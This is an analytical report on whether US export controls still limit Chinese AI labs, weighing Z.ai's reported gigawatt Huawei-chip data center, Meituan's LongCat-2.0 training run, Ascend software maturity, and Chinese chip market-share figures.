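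Meituan's numbers are consistent with each other, but they suggest an inefficient run. The model card puts pre-training at "millions of accelerator-days". If that means 2 million, and the model needed about 10²⁵ calculations, each accelerator averaged less than 0.06 petaflops, around 15% of the rated speed of a 910C die. That average includes time lost to failures, and it would be lower if the run took more accelerator-days. Cunningham's estimate is similar, at 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 accelerators.

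In Meituan's own tests, LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a difficult test of software work, compared with published scores of 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham reports that outside benchmarks place it lower, near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which makes it a competent model but not a leading one.

Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls Meituan's model the largest yet trained entirely on Chinese-made chips. No outsider has verified that, and China AI Dispatch's *The Harder Half* sensibly treats the claim as "a proof of possibility, not a proof of parity".

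The table applies the usual rule of six calculations per active parameter per token, and includes Z.ai's cheaper GLM-5.3-Flash.

| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Training tokens | Calculations | Training chips, according to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 744 billion (40 billion) | 28.5 trillion | 7 × 10²⁴ | Not identified |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 33 trillion | 1 × 10²⁵ | Not identified |
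| LongCat-2.0 | 1.6 trillion (48 billion) | Over 35 trillion | 1 × 10²⁵ | Over 50,000 Chinese accelerators |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion (18 billion) | About 30 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ | Not identified |

### Linking hundreds or thousands of chips

Huawei connects the chips in a CloudMatrix 384 so closely that they work almost like one machine. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, scheduled for late 2026, links 8,192 Ascend 950DTs. Close links help most with mixture-of-experts models, because the chips must keep sending tokens to whichever experts handle them. In the Shenzhen team's tests on a CloudMatrix, this traffic took up only 14.5% of communication time.

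The approach uses a lot of electricity. By Cunningham's figures, a CloudMatrix draws about 550 kilowatts. SemiAnalysis put Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system at about 145 kilowatts, so Huawei's uses nearly four times the power for nearly twice the speed. At 1.8 kilowatts per chip, an 8,192-chip system would draw about 15 megawatts.

It also adds parts that can fail. SemiAnalysis counted 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back, in one CloudMatrix. Nvidia connects the chips inside its rack with copper cables instead. Huawei says it has reduced daily training failures by 70%, but Cunningham notes that it didn't say how many there were before, so the remaining failure rate is unknown.

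Bandwidth also differs within and between systems. A 910C can send about 390 gigabytes a second to other chips in the same CloudMatrix, but only about 50 to chips outside it. Developers therefore try to put the parts of a model that exchange the most data in the same system. Meituan says organizing its cluster into superpods with special connections between them raised training speed by roughly 30%. An 8,192-chip system would keep much more traffic on the fast network, but all the training runs described here took place before it was due.

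### CANN

CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, translates AI programs into instructions for Ascend chips. It includes a library of ready-made operations, a compiler, and software for communication between chips, according to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026). An adapter connects CANN to PyTorch, the framework most researchers use to write their models.

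CANN handles standard calculations well but has struggled with new ones. In the Shenzhen team's tests, ordinary matrix multiplication kept the relevant part of the chip more than 90% busy. The team also tested sparse attention, a newer technique that lets a model process only the most relevant parts of a long text. It kept the calculating units only about 9.5% busy and took roughly a quarter of the calculation time. Leading labs run into such problems more than other users because they change their model designs often.

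Software for serving models has similar gaps. The Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, replaces large parts of the original code. Its developers have to keep up with every change to the original, and some features available on Nvidia chips are missing.

Wider use of Chinese chips should improve their software, because each lab that adapts a model to them writes missing operations and finds faults. If it publishes the results, the next lab starts with better software. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released support for Huawei's Ascend chips in six of its programming tools. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe a trade in which Huawei gets a demanding user to improve its software and DeepSeek gets chips it couldn't otherwise buy. They consider Huawei's software already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, possibly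 2027.

One of DeepSeek's tools now runs sparse attention on Ascends at up to 98.5% of the hardware's peak, according to CFi.CN's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026). That figure is for inference, so it isn't directly comparable with the Shenzhen team's 9.5%, but it shows how much of the hardware's performance careful programming can recover. AI may also speed up this programming. The Shenzhen team used an AI agent to tune some of its code, and as such agents improve, CUDA's head start of almost two decades should matter less.

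Work on CANN doesn't carry over to other Chinese chips. The *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training an image model on 224 accelerators from Hygon. Even at that scale, the developers needed the supplier's engineers to help repair individual operations and get a stable run. Cunningham notes that different brands also can't easily share one large training job. If the Z.ai site mixes brands, Z.ai would probably have to give each one separate work, which suits inference and experiments better than one huge training run.

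### Running finished models

Z.ai reported in August that software improvements had tripled the performance of its 100,000-chip domestic cluster for GLM-5.3-Flash since the first version. Li reported that its cost per token had also fallen by about 80% since the start of the year. In a headline that month, Wallstreetcn quoted SemiAnalysis as saying that Nvidia's "moat", its protection against competitors, was being tested again.

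Better software, smaller models and busier machines reduce the cost per token on any chip, so the 80% reduction doesn't show that Chinese chips are as cheap to run as Nvidia's. The figure is also hard to reconcile with Z.ai's accounts. Z.ai's average price per token roughly doubled over the same period, so if this business had been breaking even in January, its gross margin would have reached about 90%. Its actual margin for the half year was 24.6%. Either the business began the year with heavy losses on each token, most of the savings came late, or the 80% leaves out some costs.

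DeepSeek has published more detailed evidence. On 1 December 2026, it released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascends (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). DeepSeek said the chips were already handling large amounts of user traffic. According to figures iFeng reported, the model typically began answering within 277 milliseconds on Ascend 950DTs, despite inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens, and then produced about 138 tokens a second for each user.

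DeepSeek also reported that each chip processed 929,600 input tokens a second, but 97.2% of these were already stored from earlier requests, so the chip computed only about 26,000 a second. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, a fully loaded chip earned 117.9 yuan an hour. At that rate, it would take about three months to bring in the 250,000 yuan that suppliers were asking for a 950DT, before the cost of electricity and other equipment. DeepSeek published no comparable figures for Nvidia chips. Still, these response times are good enough for a commercial service, and the disclosure shows that some 950DTs were in use by the start of December.

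Inference on Chinese chips can also help training indirectly. Brokers cited by CFi.CN expect labs to move inference to Ascend chips, which would free their Nvidia chips for training. Z.ai could benefit from the new data center this way even if it never trained a model there.

### What would a model from the Z.ai site have to show?

To show that it can train a leading model at the new data center, Z.ai would have to pre-train one from scratch on the site's chips, not just refine or serve an existing one. A convincing technical report would state which chips were used, how many there were, how long the run took, how fully the chips were utilized, and how much time was lost to failures. Outside testers would then have to find that the model performs about as well as the best ones trained on Nvidia chips.

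Z.ai wouldn't need to fill the site to train a leading model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete a training run of that size in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. A gigawatt site would hold slightly more chips than that when one-tenth full. But a lab also has to test designs and data beforehand, and the final run may account for only a fifth or less of the computing needed to develop a model, so Z.ai would need the chips for many months.

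No model that meets this standard appears to have been released by early December 2026. GLM-5.3 has the same design and size as GLM-5.2 and improved mainly through more reinforcement learning. GLM-5.3-Flash is a new model small enough that 10,000 Ascend 950s could have pre-trained it in about three weeks, but Z.ai has mentioned using domestic chips only to serve it. The best candidate is Z.ai's next base model, which was still in training at the end of August.

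## Does the site show that export controls no longer stop Chinese labs from scaling?

On present evidence, the site doesn't show that export controls have stopped limiting Chinese labs. If it is full of working chips, the controls can't stop a Chinese lab from assembling a very large cluster. But Chinese labs could still be paying more, waiting longer and ending up with less computing than they would without the controls. The best evidence that they are came in November 2026, four months after the site's reported completion, when Z.ai's next flagship model was late. A person familiar with the matter said that new American limits on overseas computing could delay it further. A lab with a gigawatt of working Chinese chips would have much less reason to worry about losing rented American ones.

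### The claim

The strongest version of this claim is iXBT's headline that US sanctions no longer hinder the scaling of model training. In the article itself, Darth Sahara wrote more cautiously that the site would be one of the clearest examples of Chinese developers getting around the restrictions "if the information is confirmed". The article's only listed source is The Next Web, so it adds no evidence of its own.

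The Next Web wrote that Chinese labs "can keep scaling" without the chips the rest of the industry uses, and that the site changes the debate about how effective the controls can be. It also warned that building a cluster doesn't prove that it can train a leading model as efficiently as Nvidia chips can, and said the next GLM model would be the real test. The GLM models released since then don't provide that test, because they either reuse an older base model or are small.

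The iXBT headline's "no longer hinder" is a much stronger claim than The Next Web's "can keep scaling". A single delay caused by the controls would disprove the headline but not The Next Web's claim.

Named policy experts appear to have rarely used the site as evidence. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) instead quotes Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA–Albright Stonebridge Group, on Meituan's LongCat-2.0. Triolo said that training such a large model on domestic hardware "would have been inconceivable in October 2022", when the controls began. LongCat-2.0 is a better example than the Z.ai site because Meituan made its claim openly and released the model. It supports the view that Chinese chips have become usable for training, but the controls may still be slowing Chinese labs down.

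### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument from the Z.ai site goes roughly like this:

1. The US government put Z.ai on the Entity List and cut it off from Nvidia chips.
2. Z.ai built a gigawatt data center with Chinese chips anyway.
3. A data center of that size can train leading models.
4. The controls therefore no longer stop Chinese labs from scaling.

The Entity List kept Z.ai from buying Nvidia chips, but probably not from using them. Z.ai could still rent them abroad, and its technical report on GLM-5 suggests that it used Nvidia chips for reinforcement learning. Z.ai had hoped to finish training its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and release it by the end of 2026, but the November rule on overseas data centers could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese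 AI model development* (2026). The rule would hardly affect the schedule unless Z.ai was relying on American chips in other countries for at least part of the work. The report of a possible delay comes from one unnamed person, but if it's right, Z.ai is a poor example of a lab that scaled up without Nvidia.

It is also uncertain how much Z.ai has built. Only part of the site was running in July, and another company probably owns most of it. Triolo's impressions from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that month are consistent with this. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), he thought Z.ai was more likely to rent capacity from Huawei or a state-backed cloud company than to operate a whole Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which would draw about 15 megawatts, or 1.5% of a gigawatt. Triolo was not writing about the new site and may not have taken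 it into account, but he clearly didn't think Z.ai ran hundreds of thousands of its own Huawei chips.

A cluster's power rating doesn't show what training it can handle. Triolo also wrote that Z.ai had trained "a version of GLM-5.2" on Huawei's chips. He didn't say which stage of training this was or how many chips it used, so the doubts about that model remain.

Even if the first three steps were true, the conclusion would also assume that the controls were meant to keep any Chinese lab from having a large cluster. McGuire, who supports the controls, describes their goal as maximizing the American advantage by "hindering" China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale. By that standard, the controls could succeed even if a Chinese lab built a large cluster.

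### Five meanings of "effective"

People who argue about whether the controls work often mean different things by "work", and the Z.ai site is much more relevant to some of those meanings than to others.

| The controls work if they | What the site adds | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deny Chinese labs any large cluster | Counts against the controls, more so the fuller it is | Z.ai's 100,000 domestic chips and Huawei's Horinger campus already count against them |
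| Deny them leading models | Almost nothing until Z.ai releases a model trained there | Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models |
| Delay their models | Would count against the controls if it were full | GLM-5.5 may slip further for lack of overseas computing |
| Raise their costs | Counts in favor, since Chinese chips need more power for the same work | Prices of Huawei's chips rose during 2026 |
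| Preserve an American lead in computing | Very little | Huawei's 2026 output is less than 4% of Nvidia's |

Anyone who wanted the controls to prevent large clusters altogether didn't need the Z.ai site to be disappointed, because Horinger is already one.

Kimi K3 is better evidence that the controls failed to deny China leading models. Gordon reported that Moonshot's own benchmarks ranked it among the top three models and that one independent ranking put it first. But Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing it, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), citing The Information. If so, Moonshot succeeded because the controls still allowed it to rent chips overseas, and its success is little evidence of what Chinese chips can do. BIS has since tried to restrict such rentals.

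The evidence that export controls delay Chinese labs is mixed. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the missed date partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's better safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Export controls didn't cause that part of the delay, but the source expected the new chip rule to cause a further one. Moonshot likewise expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. KIberblick calculates that Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, would then arrive around the middle of 2027.

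A gigawatt site with most of its chips installed should have protected Z.ai from this, since even a tenth of a gigawatt of Ascend 950DTs could train a model of about this size in roughly seven weeks. But the 950DT was not due in volume until late in the year, and moving a half-trained model from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's would take time. The expected delay therefore suggests that Z.ai couldn't simply switch to the site, but it doesn't prove that the site is nearly empty.

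The site is evidence that the controls raise Chinese labs' costs. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society heard repeatedly in Shanghai that the labs also spend engineers' time adapting models to Chinese chips. On Z.ai's August earnings call, its board secretary, Xiao Lei, said the main question about domestic chips was no longer whether they could run models but whether they were economical, Eastmoney reported. That is real progress for Chinese chips, but their cost was still an open question for a company using 100,000 of them.

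George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, is more optimistic about cost and told Gordon that a Chinese company could buy ten local chips for the price of one Nvidia chip. Published prices don't support this for Huawei's current chips. A B300 costs $40,000, which would buy one or two Ascend 950DTs, or three or four 950PR cards, which have slower memory. Chen's ratio might hold for much weaker local chips or for smuggled Nvidia chips with a large markup, but that markup would be an effect of the controls.

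### What would Z.ai have built with Nvidia chips?

The effect of the controls on Z.ai is the difference between the computing power it has and what it would have had without them. Nobody can observe the second amount, but it is possible to put rough limits on it.

With the same gigawatt of power, Z.ai would have had 2.5 to 4.4 times as much computing capacity if it had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips instead of Huawei's.

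Z.ai probably couldn't have paid for that many Blackwells, so a comparison at equal cost is more realistic. In a building at Chinese prices, a gigawatt of Blackwells would cost around $32 billion, compared with $20 billion for 910Cs and $27 billion for 950DTs. If Z.ai had spent all of the roughly $4.6 billion it has raised on the stock market on computing, it could have bought:

| Chips | Share of a gigawatt site | H100e |
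|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 14% | 170,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 23% | 110,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 17% | 46,000 |

By this estimate, the controls reduce the computing power Z.ai can buy by between a third and three quarters. The 910C figure is generous because it uses the 16-bit score. McGuire also notes that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performed only 60% as well as an H100. But a company that mainly runs finished models would lose less than the table suggests, because Huawei's chips compare better on memory speed.

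Chinese companies' choices also suggest that they would have bought Nvidia chips. In June 2026, large companies were increasingly buying Nvidia's B300 directly despite the controls, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news. Triolo expected Moonshot to keep training its flagship models on Nvidia chips as long as it could get thousands of Blackwells, because Nvidia's software is mature and makes Moonshot's researchers more productive. He thought Moonshot and Alibaba would move inference and smaller jobs to Huawei first, and their main training runs only after the Ascend 950 had proved reliable or if Nvidia chips became too risky to depend on.

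Beijing also held up imports of the H200, and it might have pushed Z.ai toward domestic chips even if the United States had let the company buy any chip it wanted. But McGuire thinks Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. If so, Beijing would probably have dropped it had the United States lifted the controls generally.

Analysts also disagree about how much a lack of money would have limited Chinese labs without the controls. Kyle Chan told a House select committee in April 2026 that scarce capital and export controls both hold Chinese labs back. He compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025. McGuire argues that Chinese companies spend less because they can't get the chips. If he is right, their lower spending is largely another effect of the controls, and the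 comparison at equal cost understates how much the controls have limited Z.ai.

Z.ai's case gives McGuire some support. Gordon reported that investors at times valued the company at over HK$1 trillion ($127.6 billion) in 2026, although its 2025 revenue was only $106 million. In July, Z.ai sold $4 billion of shares, about 3% of that valuation. Investors might well have paid for far more chips if the company had been able to buy them. The answer is less clear for larger companies, since Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all spent more cash than they brought in during the second quarter.

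### How much should one site change anyone's mind?

A piece of evidence favors one explanation over another only if it would be more likely under that explanation. Suppose the choice is between two accounts of the world. Either the controls are failing, and Chinese labs can get about as much useful computing as they would have had anyway, or the controls still limit them while Beijing pays for substitutes. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the news:

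Odds after the report = odds before it × (chance of the report if the controls are failing ÷ chance of the report if they are still limiting)

The report of Z.ai's site would not be surprising even if the controls were still limiting Chinese labs. China was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centers over five years, according to The Next Web. That would pay for 11 to 15 one-gigawatt sites at $20 billion to $27 billion each. Chinese developers can also put up buildings faster than they can get chips, and a lab on the Entity List has few alternatives to Chinese hardware. Somebody was therefore likely to announce a gigawatt site with Chinese chips and start with part of it. There's no public evidence that Beijing paid for this one, but a commercial landlord could have built it for the same reasons.

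The report of a data center built on Chinese chips would be somewhat more likely if the controls were failing, depending on how they were failing. Such a site would be almost inevitable if Chinese chips were plentiful and capable, but a little odd if the controls were failing because Nvidia chips were getting into China.

The following calculation uses illustrative probabilities and assumes someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the controls are failing.

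| Evidence | Chance if failing | Chance if still limiting | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous report of a partly running site | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| Independent proof that the site is full and working | 30% | 3% | 71% |

The anonymous report is weak evidence either way, because we would expect it under both accounts. Proof of a full site would matter much more, since such a site would need about 40% of all the Ascends Huawei is expected to make in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage. Headlines that treated the report as proof made it seem several times more informative than it was.

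The estimate should also account for the later news that GLM-5.5 is expected to be delayed for lack of overseas computing. If such a delay is half as likely when the controls are failing as when they are working, the probability that they are failing drops from 27% to 16%, which is lower than it was before the news of the site.

### Signs that computing is still short

Moonshot gave the clearest sign of a shortage in July, when it stopped accepting new subscribers days after releasing Kimi K3. Companies rarely turn away paying customers they can serve. But the shortage was in computing power for inference, and sudden demand for a very large model might have temporarily overwhelmed any lab.

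Tang Jie's remark in August about limited computing is more ambiguous. He put Chinese labs' training data at about 30 trillion to 50 trillion tokens, compared scaling a model to turning several knobs, and said Z.ai had chosen the post-training knob this time. Critics had said that post-training was all Z.ai could do, so a shortage of computing was a convenient explanation. But Z.ai was willing to build larger models, since the GLM-5.5 it had planned for November has about four times as many parameters as GLM-5.

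In Shanghai in July, Graylin found that people at Chinese labs wanted more advanced chips but had organized their work around the shortage, which he calls "a managed condition rather than a crisis". They repeatedly described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind the leading ones, and one person called them "less than H100". The labs still trained leading models largely on Blackwell-class chips that they accessed through partners abroad.

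The people Graylin met had a reason to emphasize the shortage. They wanted Washington to take Chinese companies off its blacklists, and several argued that labs without enough computing would cut corners on safety. What they told him about overseas Blackwells is more credible because it went against their interest by inviting the restriction that BIS introduced four months later.

Z.ai has considered designing its own chip because demand and export controls were making computing a growing constraint, Liu and Osawa report in *China's AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip*, citing three people with direct knowledge of the plan. A new chip would take years and would need the same scarce Chinese processors and memory as everyone else's, so Z.ai must expect the constraint to last. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have also publicly called limited access to advanced chips the major constraint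 on their AI ambitions, David Feith wrote in a June 2026 piece published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank.

### Do these shortages show that the controls work?

American labs are short of computing power too. McGuire wrote that Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand, so a Chinese lab's complaint about a shortage isn't enough to show that export controls caused it. But an American lab can outbid its rivals or wait its turn for the best chips, while Z.ai can't lawfully buy them at any price without a license, which Washington denies by default. SpaceX's Colossus 2 also has more than 14 times as much computing power as the 100,000 domestic chips that Z.ai reported in August would provide.

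Scarcity can also make labs more efficient. Grace Shao, an analyst who writes the newsletter AI Proem, told Gordon that many Chinese labs are so short of computing, capital and talent that they use what they have cautiously. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. According to The Business Times, the company says a new design lets the model match others with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters. If outside tests confirm this, Z.ai can get the same performance from a much smaller training run.

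Low prices are weaker evidence of efficiency. In July, a million output tokens cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and $0.87 from DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Kimi K3, the Chinese model closest to Fable in ability, cost $15. Some of the difference comes from the Chinese models' efficiency, but Chinese companies also accept thin margins to win customers, and Anthropic's prices have to cover more research.

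More efficient methods reduce the damage that the controls do to Chinese labs, but they can't eliminate it unless those methods stay in China. Chinese labs publish many of their methods and release their models' weights, so American labs can use the same ideas on more chips. Efficiency most helps labs that need only a fixed amount of computing, such as one serving a good but not leading model.

The strongest counterargument is that the shortage may be temporary. Triolo expected more Chinese clusters and Huawei SuperPoDs to be available by the end of 2026, and thought the Atlas 950 could be a "game changer" once leading developers had tested it. He also expected Chinese developers to get more access to advanced Nvidia chips abroad, but the November rule has made that less likely.

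Supply would have to grow very fast to end the shortage. McGuire estimates that the computing used in leading training runs has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018. Based on Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's output in H100e is growing by about 45% in 2026, if nearly all its 2025 chips were 910Cs. Chips from one year keep working in the next, so the combined stock from both years is about 2.5 times the first year's output, still well short of 4.2. A few favored labs could still get enough chips to keep up while the rest of the country fell behind.

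Graylin concludes that the policy is "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly". He thinks the controls do hamper the leading labs, but that the labs' workarounds have become permanent, so each further restriction achieves less. The news about GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 suggests that at least one further restriction could still achieve a good deal. Whether the effect lasts depends on how quickly the labs can replace the overseas computing they lose.

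### Is Huawei's output evidence that the controls work?

McGuire wrote in December 2025 that Huawei "is evidence that the controls are working," not a reason to loosen them. He expected Huawei's 2026 chips to be weaker than its best chip at the time, and Nvidia's best chip to go from five times as powerful as Huawei's to seventeen times by late 2027. Even on assumptions he considered very aggressive, he projected that the total computing power of Huawei's output would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

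The forecast has been fairly accurate. Huawei is making more chips than in McGuire's middle case, but its output as a share of Nvidia's is no higher than he allowed for. SMIC's manufacturing problems, which he suspected, also seem to explain why the Ascend 950 is weak.

Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's is a weak test of the controls because almost no result would show them failing. McGuire calculated that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half as much as Nvidia. But Nvidia supplies most of the world, and a Chinese lab doesn't need half of Nvidia's output to train a leading model. By this measure, the controls could appear to be working even in a year when several Chinese labs trained models on Chinese chips that matched the best American ones.

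McGuire's article contains better tests. He expected no Huawei chip to surpass Nvidia's H200 before the Ascend 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027. Huawei has since moved the training version of that chip forward by three quarters. If that change is measured from the date McGuire used, the chip is now due in early 2027. Shipping it in large numbers by then would count against his view that Huawei had hit a ceiling.

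McGuire also warned that selling China millions of H200s could let it build some of the largest AI data centers in the world, which implies that it couldn't do so without them. By his count, the largest site operating when he wrote held the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. A Z.ai site full of Huawei chips would have matched or exceeded that figure within eight months, without any H200s. Proof that such a site exists would seriously weaken his argument. But the 100,000 domestic chips that Z.ai has reported are equivalent to little more than a quarter of that figure at most.

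## Did the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Controls that hold back Chinese AI labs can still help Chinese chipmakers, and some critics think the help will outweigh the harm in the long run. The controls probably did give Huawei and its rivals customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. But the controls on memory and equipment also limit how many of those customers Huawei can supply, and by 2026 Beijing was itself keeping out the best chips that US rules allowed Nvidia to sell in China.

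### The backfire argument

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of this argument. In May 2025 he called export control "a failure" (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). He later told an American policy group that giving up a market the size of China made little strategic sense and had "already largely backfired" (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*).

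Huang has a large financial interest in the question, which is a reason to check his numbers but doesn't make him wrong. Nvidia wrote down $5.5 billion of inventory in spring 2025 after Washington began to require licenses for its H20 chips. That August, he told investors that China could be a $50 billion market for Nvidia that year and grow by 50% a year, according to Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025).

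Graylin makes part of the same case, arguing that Chinese labs' workarounds have become permanent. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that breakthroughs had eased his worries about the controls. Ren said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies that aimed for over 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Ren had reasons to sound confident in front of Xi, whose government supports the effort.

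Z.ai fits the argument that the controls sped up China's chip industry better than most Chinese companies. Because of the January 2025 listing, Chinese chips were the only ones it could count on owning. It then adapted its models to several Chinese brands, bought a compiler company and used more than 100,000 domestic chips. Those chips brought in sales or rental income, and the chipmakers gained a demanding user that helps improve their software. On this account, the gigawatt data center is a larger order of the same kind.

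There is much less evidence that orders have led to better chips. Designing an AI chip usually takes several years, so Z.ai's orders in 2025 can hardly have shaped the Ascend 950PR, which was in mass production by early 2026. SMIC's limitations influenced that chip's design far more. Customers' complaints can lead to better software within months, but not to better lithography machines for SMIC. More revenue lets Huawei pay for new factories and for its suppliers' work on memory, but any benefit to the chips would come mostly after 2026.

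### Chinese buyers and Nvidia's share

Chinese companies have moved toward domestic chips. In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey, 60 executives in Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail said their companies were spending 30% of their AI accelerator budgets on domestic products and expected to spend 46% over the next 12 months (Gao, 2026, *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers*).

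"Ditching" overstates this, since the same executives still planned to spend more than half of the money on foreign chips. The sample is also small, the 46% is planned spending, and companies that buy chips for banking or retail aren't the ones training leading models. According to the survey, Nvidia's share should shrink because the H20 was becoming harder to find and Beijing had urged technology companies not to use it.

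The market research firm IDC counts the chips that suppliers ship. Its 2025 figures appear in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* and its 2026 figures in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The table's 2026 numbers for the three smaller companies are their shares multiplied by the total.

| Supplier | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
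|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million (55%) | 678,000 (34%) |
| Huawei | 812,000 (20%) | 572,000 (28%) |
| Alibaba's T-Head | 265,000 (7%) | about 140,000 (7%) |
| Cambricon | 116,000 (3%) | about 100,000 (5%) |
| Baidu's Kunlunxin | 116,000 (3%) | about 80,000 (4%) |
| Whole market | about 4 million | about 2 million |

Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 chips, or 44%, from the first half of 2025. Huawei's rose by at most 270,000, replacing at most about half of that loss. The overall market was no larger than in an average half of 2025, even though Chinese demand for AI was growing quickly. This suggests Chinese suppliers could not make up for the lost Nvidia chips and meet the growing demand.

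Nvidia's 34% share also contradicts Huang's statement that it had fallen to zero. Huang may have meant only new sales by Nvidia itself, while IDC may count cards that reached customers through resellers or from stock. IDC did not say which Nvidia chips it had counted or whether they included the B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026).

That omission greatly affects what the shares mean. If all 678,000 Nvidia chips were H20s, they would provide about 100,000 H100e, and Huawei's 572,000 chips would provide three to four times as much. If they were all B300s, they would provide 1.7 million H100e, several times Huawei's total. The actual mix is probably somewhere in between, so a count of chips doesn't show whose hardware does most of China's AI computing. Nvidia still dominated the training of leading models in July, according to *China's AI chip share tops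 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

Analysts disagree about the earlier shares too. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% in 2025 and forecast 8% for Nvidia and 50% for Huawei in 2026, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Bernstein's and IDC's figures differ too much to be measures of the same thing, but they show the same trend.

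### How much money did Huawei and Cambricon gain?

Huawei doesn't publish its revenue from Ascend chips, but shipments and prices give a rough idea. At the start of 2026, a 950PR card cost about 60,000 yuan and a 910C board about 90,000. At those prices, the 572,000 chips Huawei shipped in six months would have brought in 34 billion to 51 billion yuan, a rate of about $10 billion to $15 billion a year.

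That is a lot of money for an industry trying to catch up, but only a fifth to a third of the $50 billion market that Huang says Washington handed to Huawei. Some of the rest went to other Chinese chipmakers, to Nvidia through its remaining sales, and to rented computing abroad. Chinese companies presumably never spent some of it because they couldn't get the chips.

Cambricon's revenue grew far faster, from a tiny base. Its interim report shows revenue of 2.88 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, about 44 times as much as a year earlier. Of that, 1.11 billion came in the first quarter, before Washington halted sales of the H20 in April, so the halt can't have started the boom. The earlier rules, which had left Chinese companies with nothing better than the H20, may have started it, but so may Beijing's encouragement or the general rush into AI after DeepSeek's success in January.

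### Would it have happened anyway?

China's government wanted a domestic chip industry long before the October 2022 controls. It created a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made semiconductors part of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. The effort became more urgent in 2019, when Washington cut Huawei off from advanced American technology. ABC News dates the rush toward self-sufficiency from then. Part of the push before 2022 was therefore a response to earlier American restrictions.

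For years this policy did little to change which AI chips Chinese companies bought. Huang says Nvidia had about 95% of the market before the controls. Buyers stayed with Nvidia in the year after October 2022, when it could still sell them the slightly modified A800 and H800. CSIS puts Nvidia's disclosed sales to China over those 12 months at more than $9 billion, though this includes some chips that few people use for AI. It also cites reporting that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling, because the legal chips were good enough. Chinese buyers turned to Huawei in large numbers only after Washington blocked sales of the A800 and H800. This timing is the best evidence that the controls caused much of the early shift.

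Since 2025, however, Beijing has turned away American chips that Washington was willing to sell:

- In September 2025, several Chinese companies had begun to test Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, a chip for the Chinese market, and then stopped, Axios reported, citing the Financial Times. Huang said he was "disappointed".
- By May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, which had applied for 3.4 million. Its records, which a House committee released in November, still marked the approved chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).
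- In November 2026, Beijing was still holding back large-scale imports of the H200. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes this to a reluctance to rely more on American technology, despite demand from Chinese companies.

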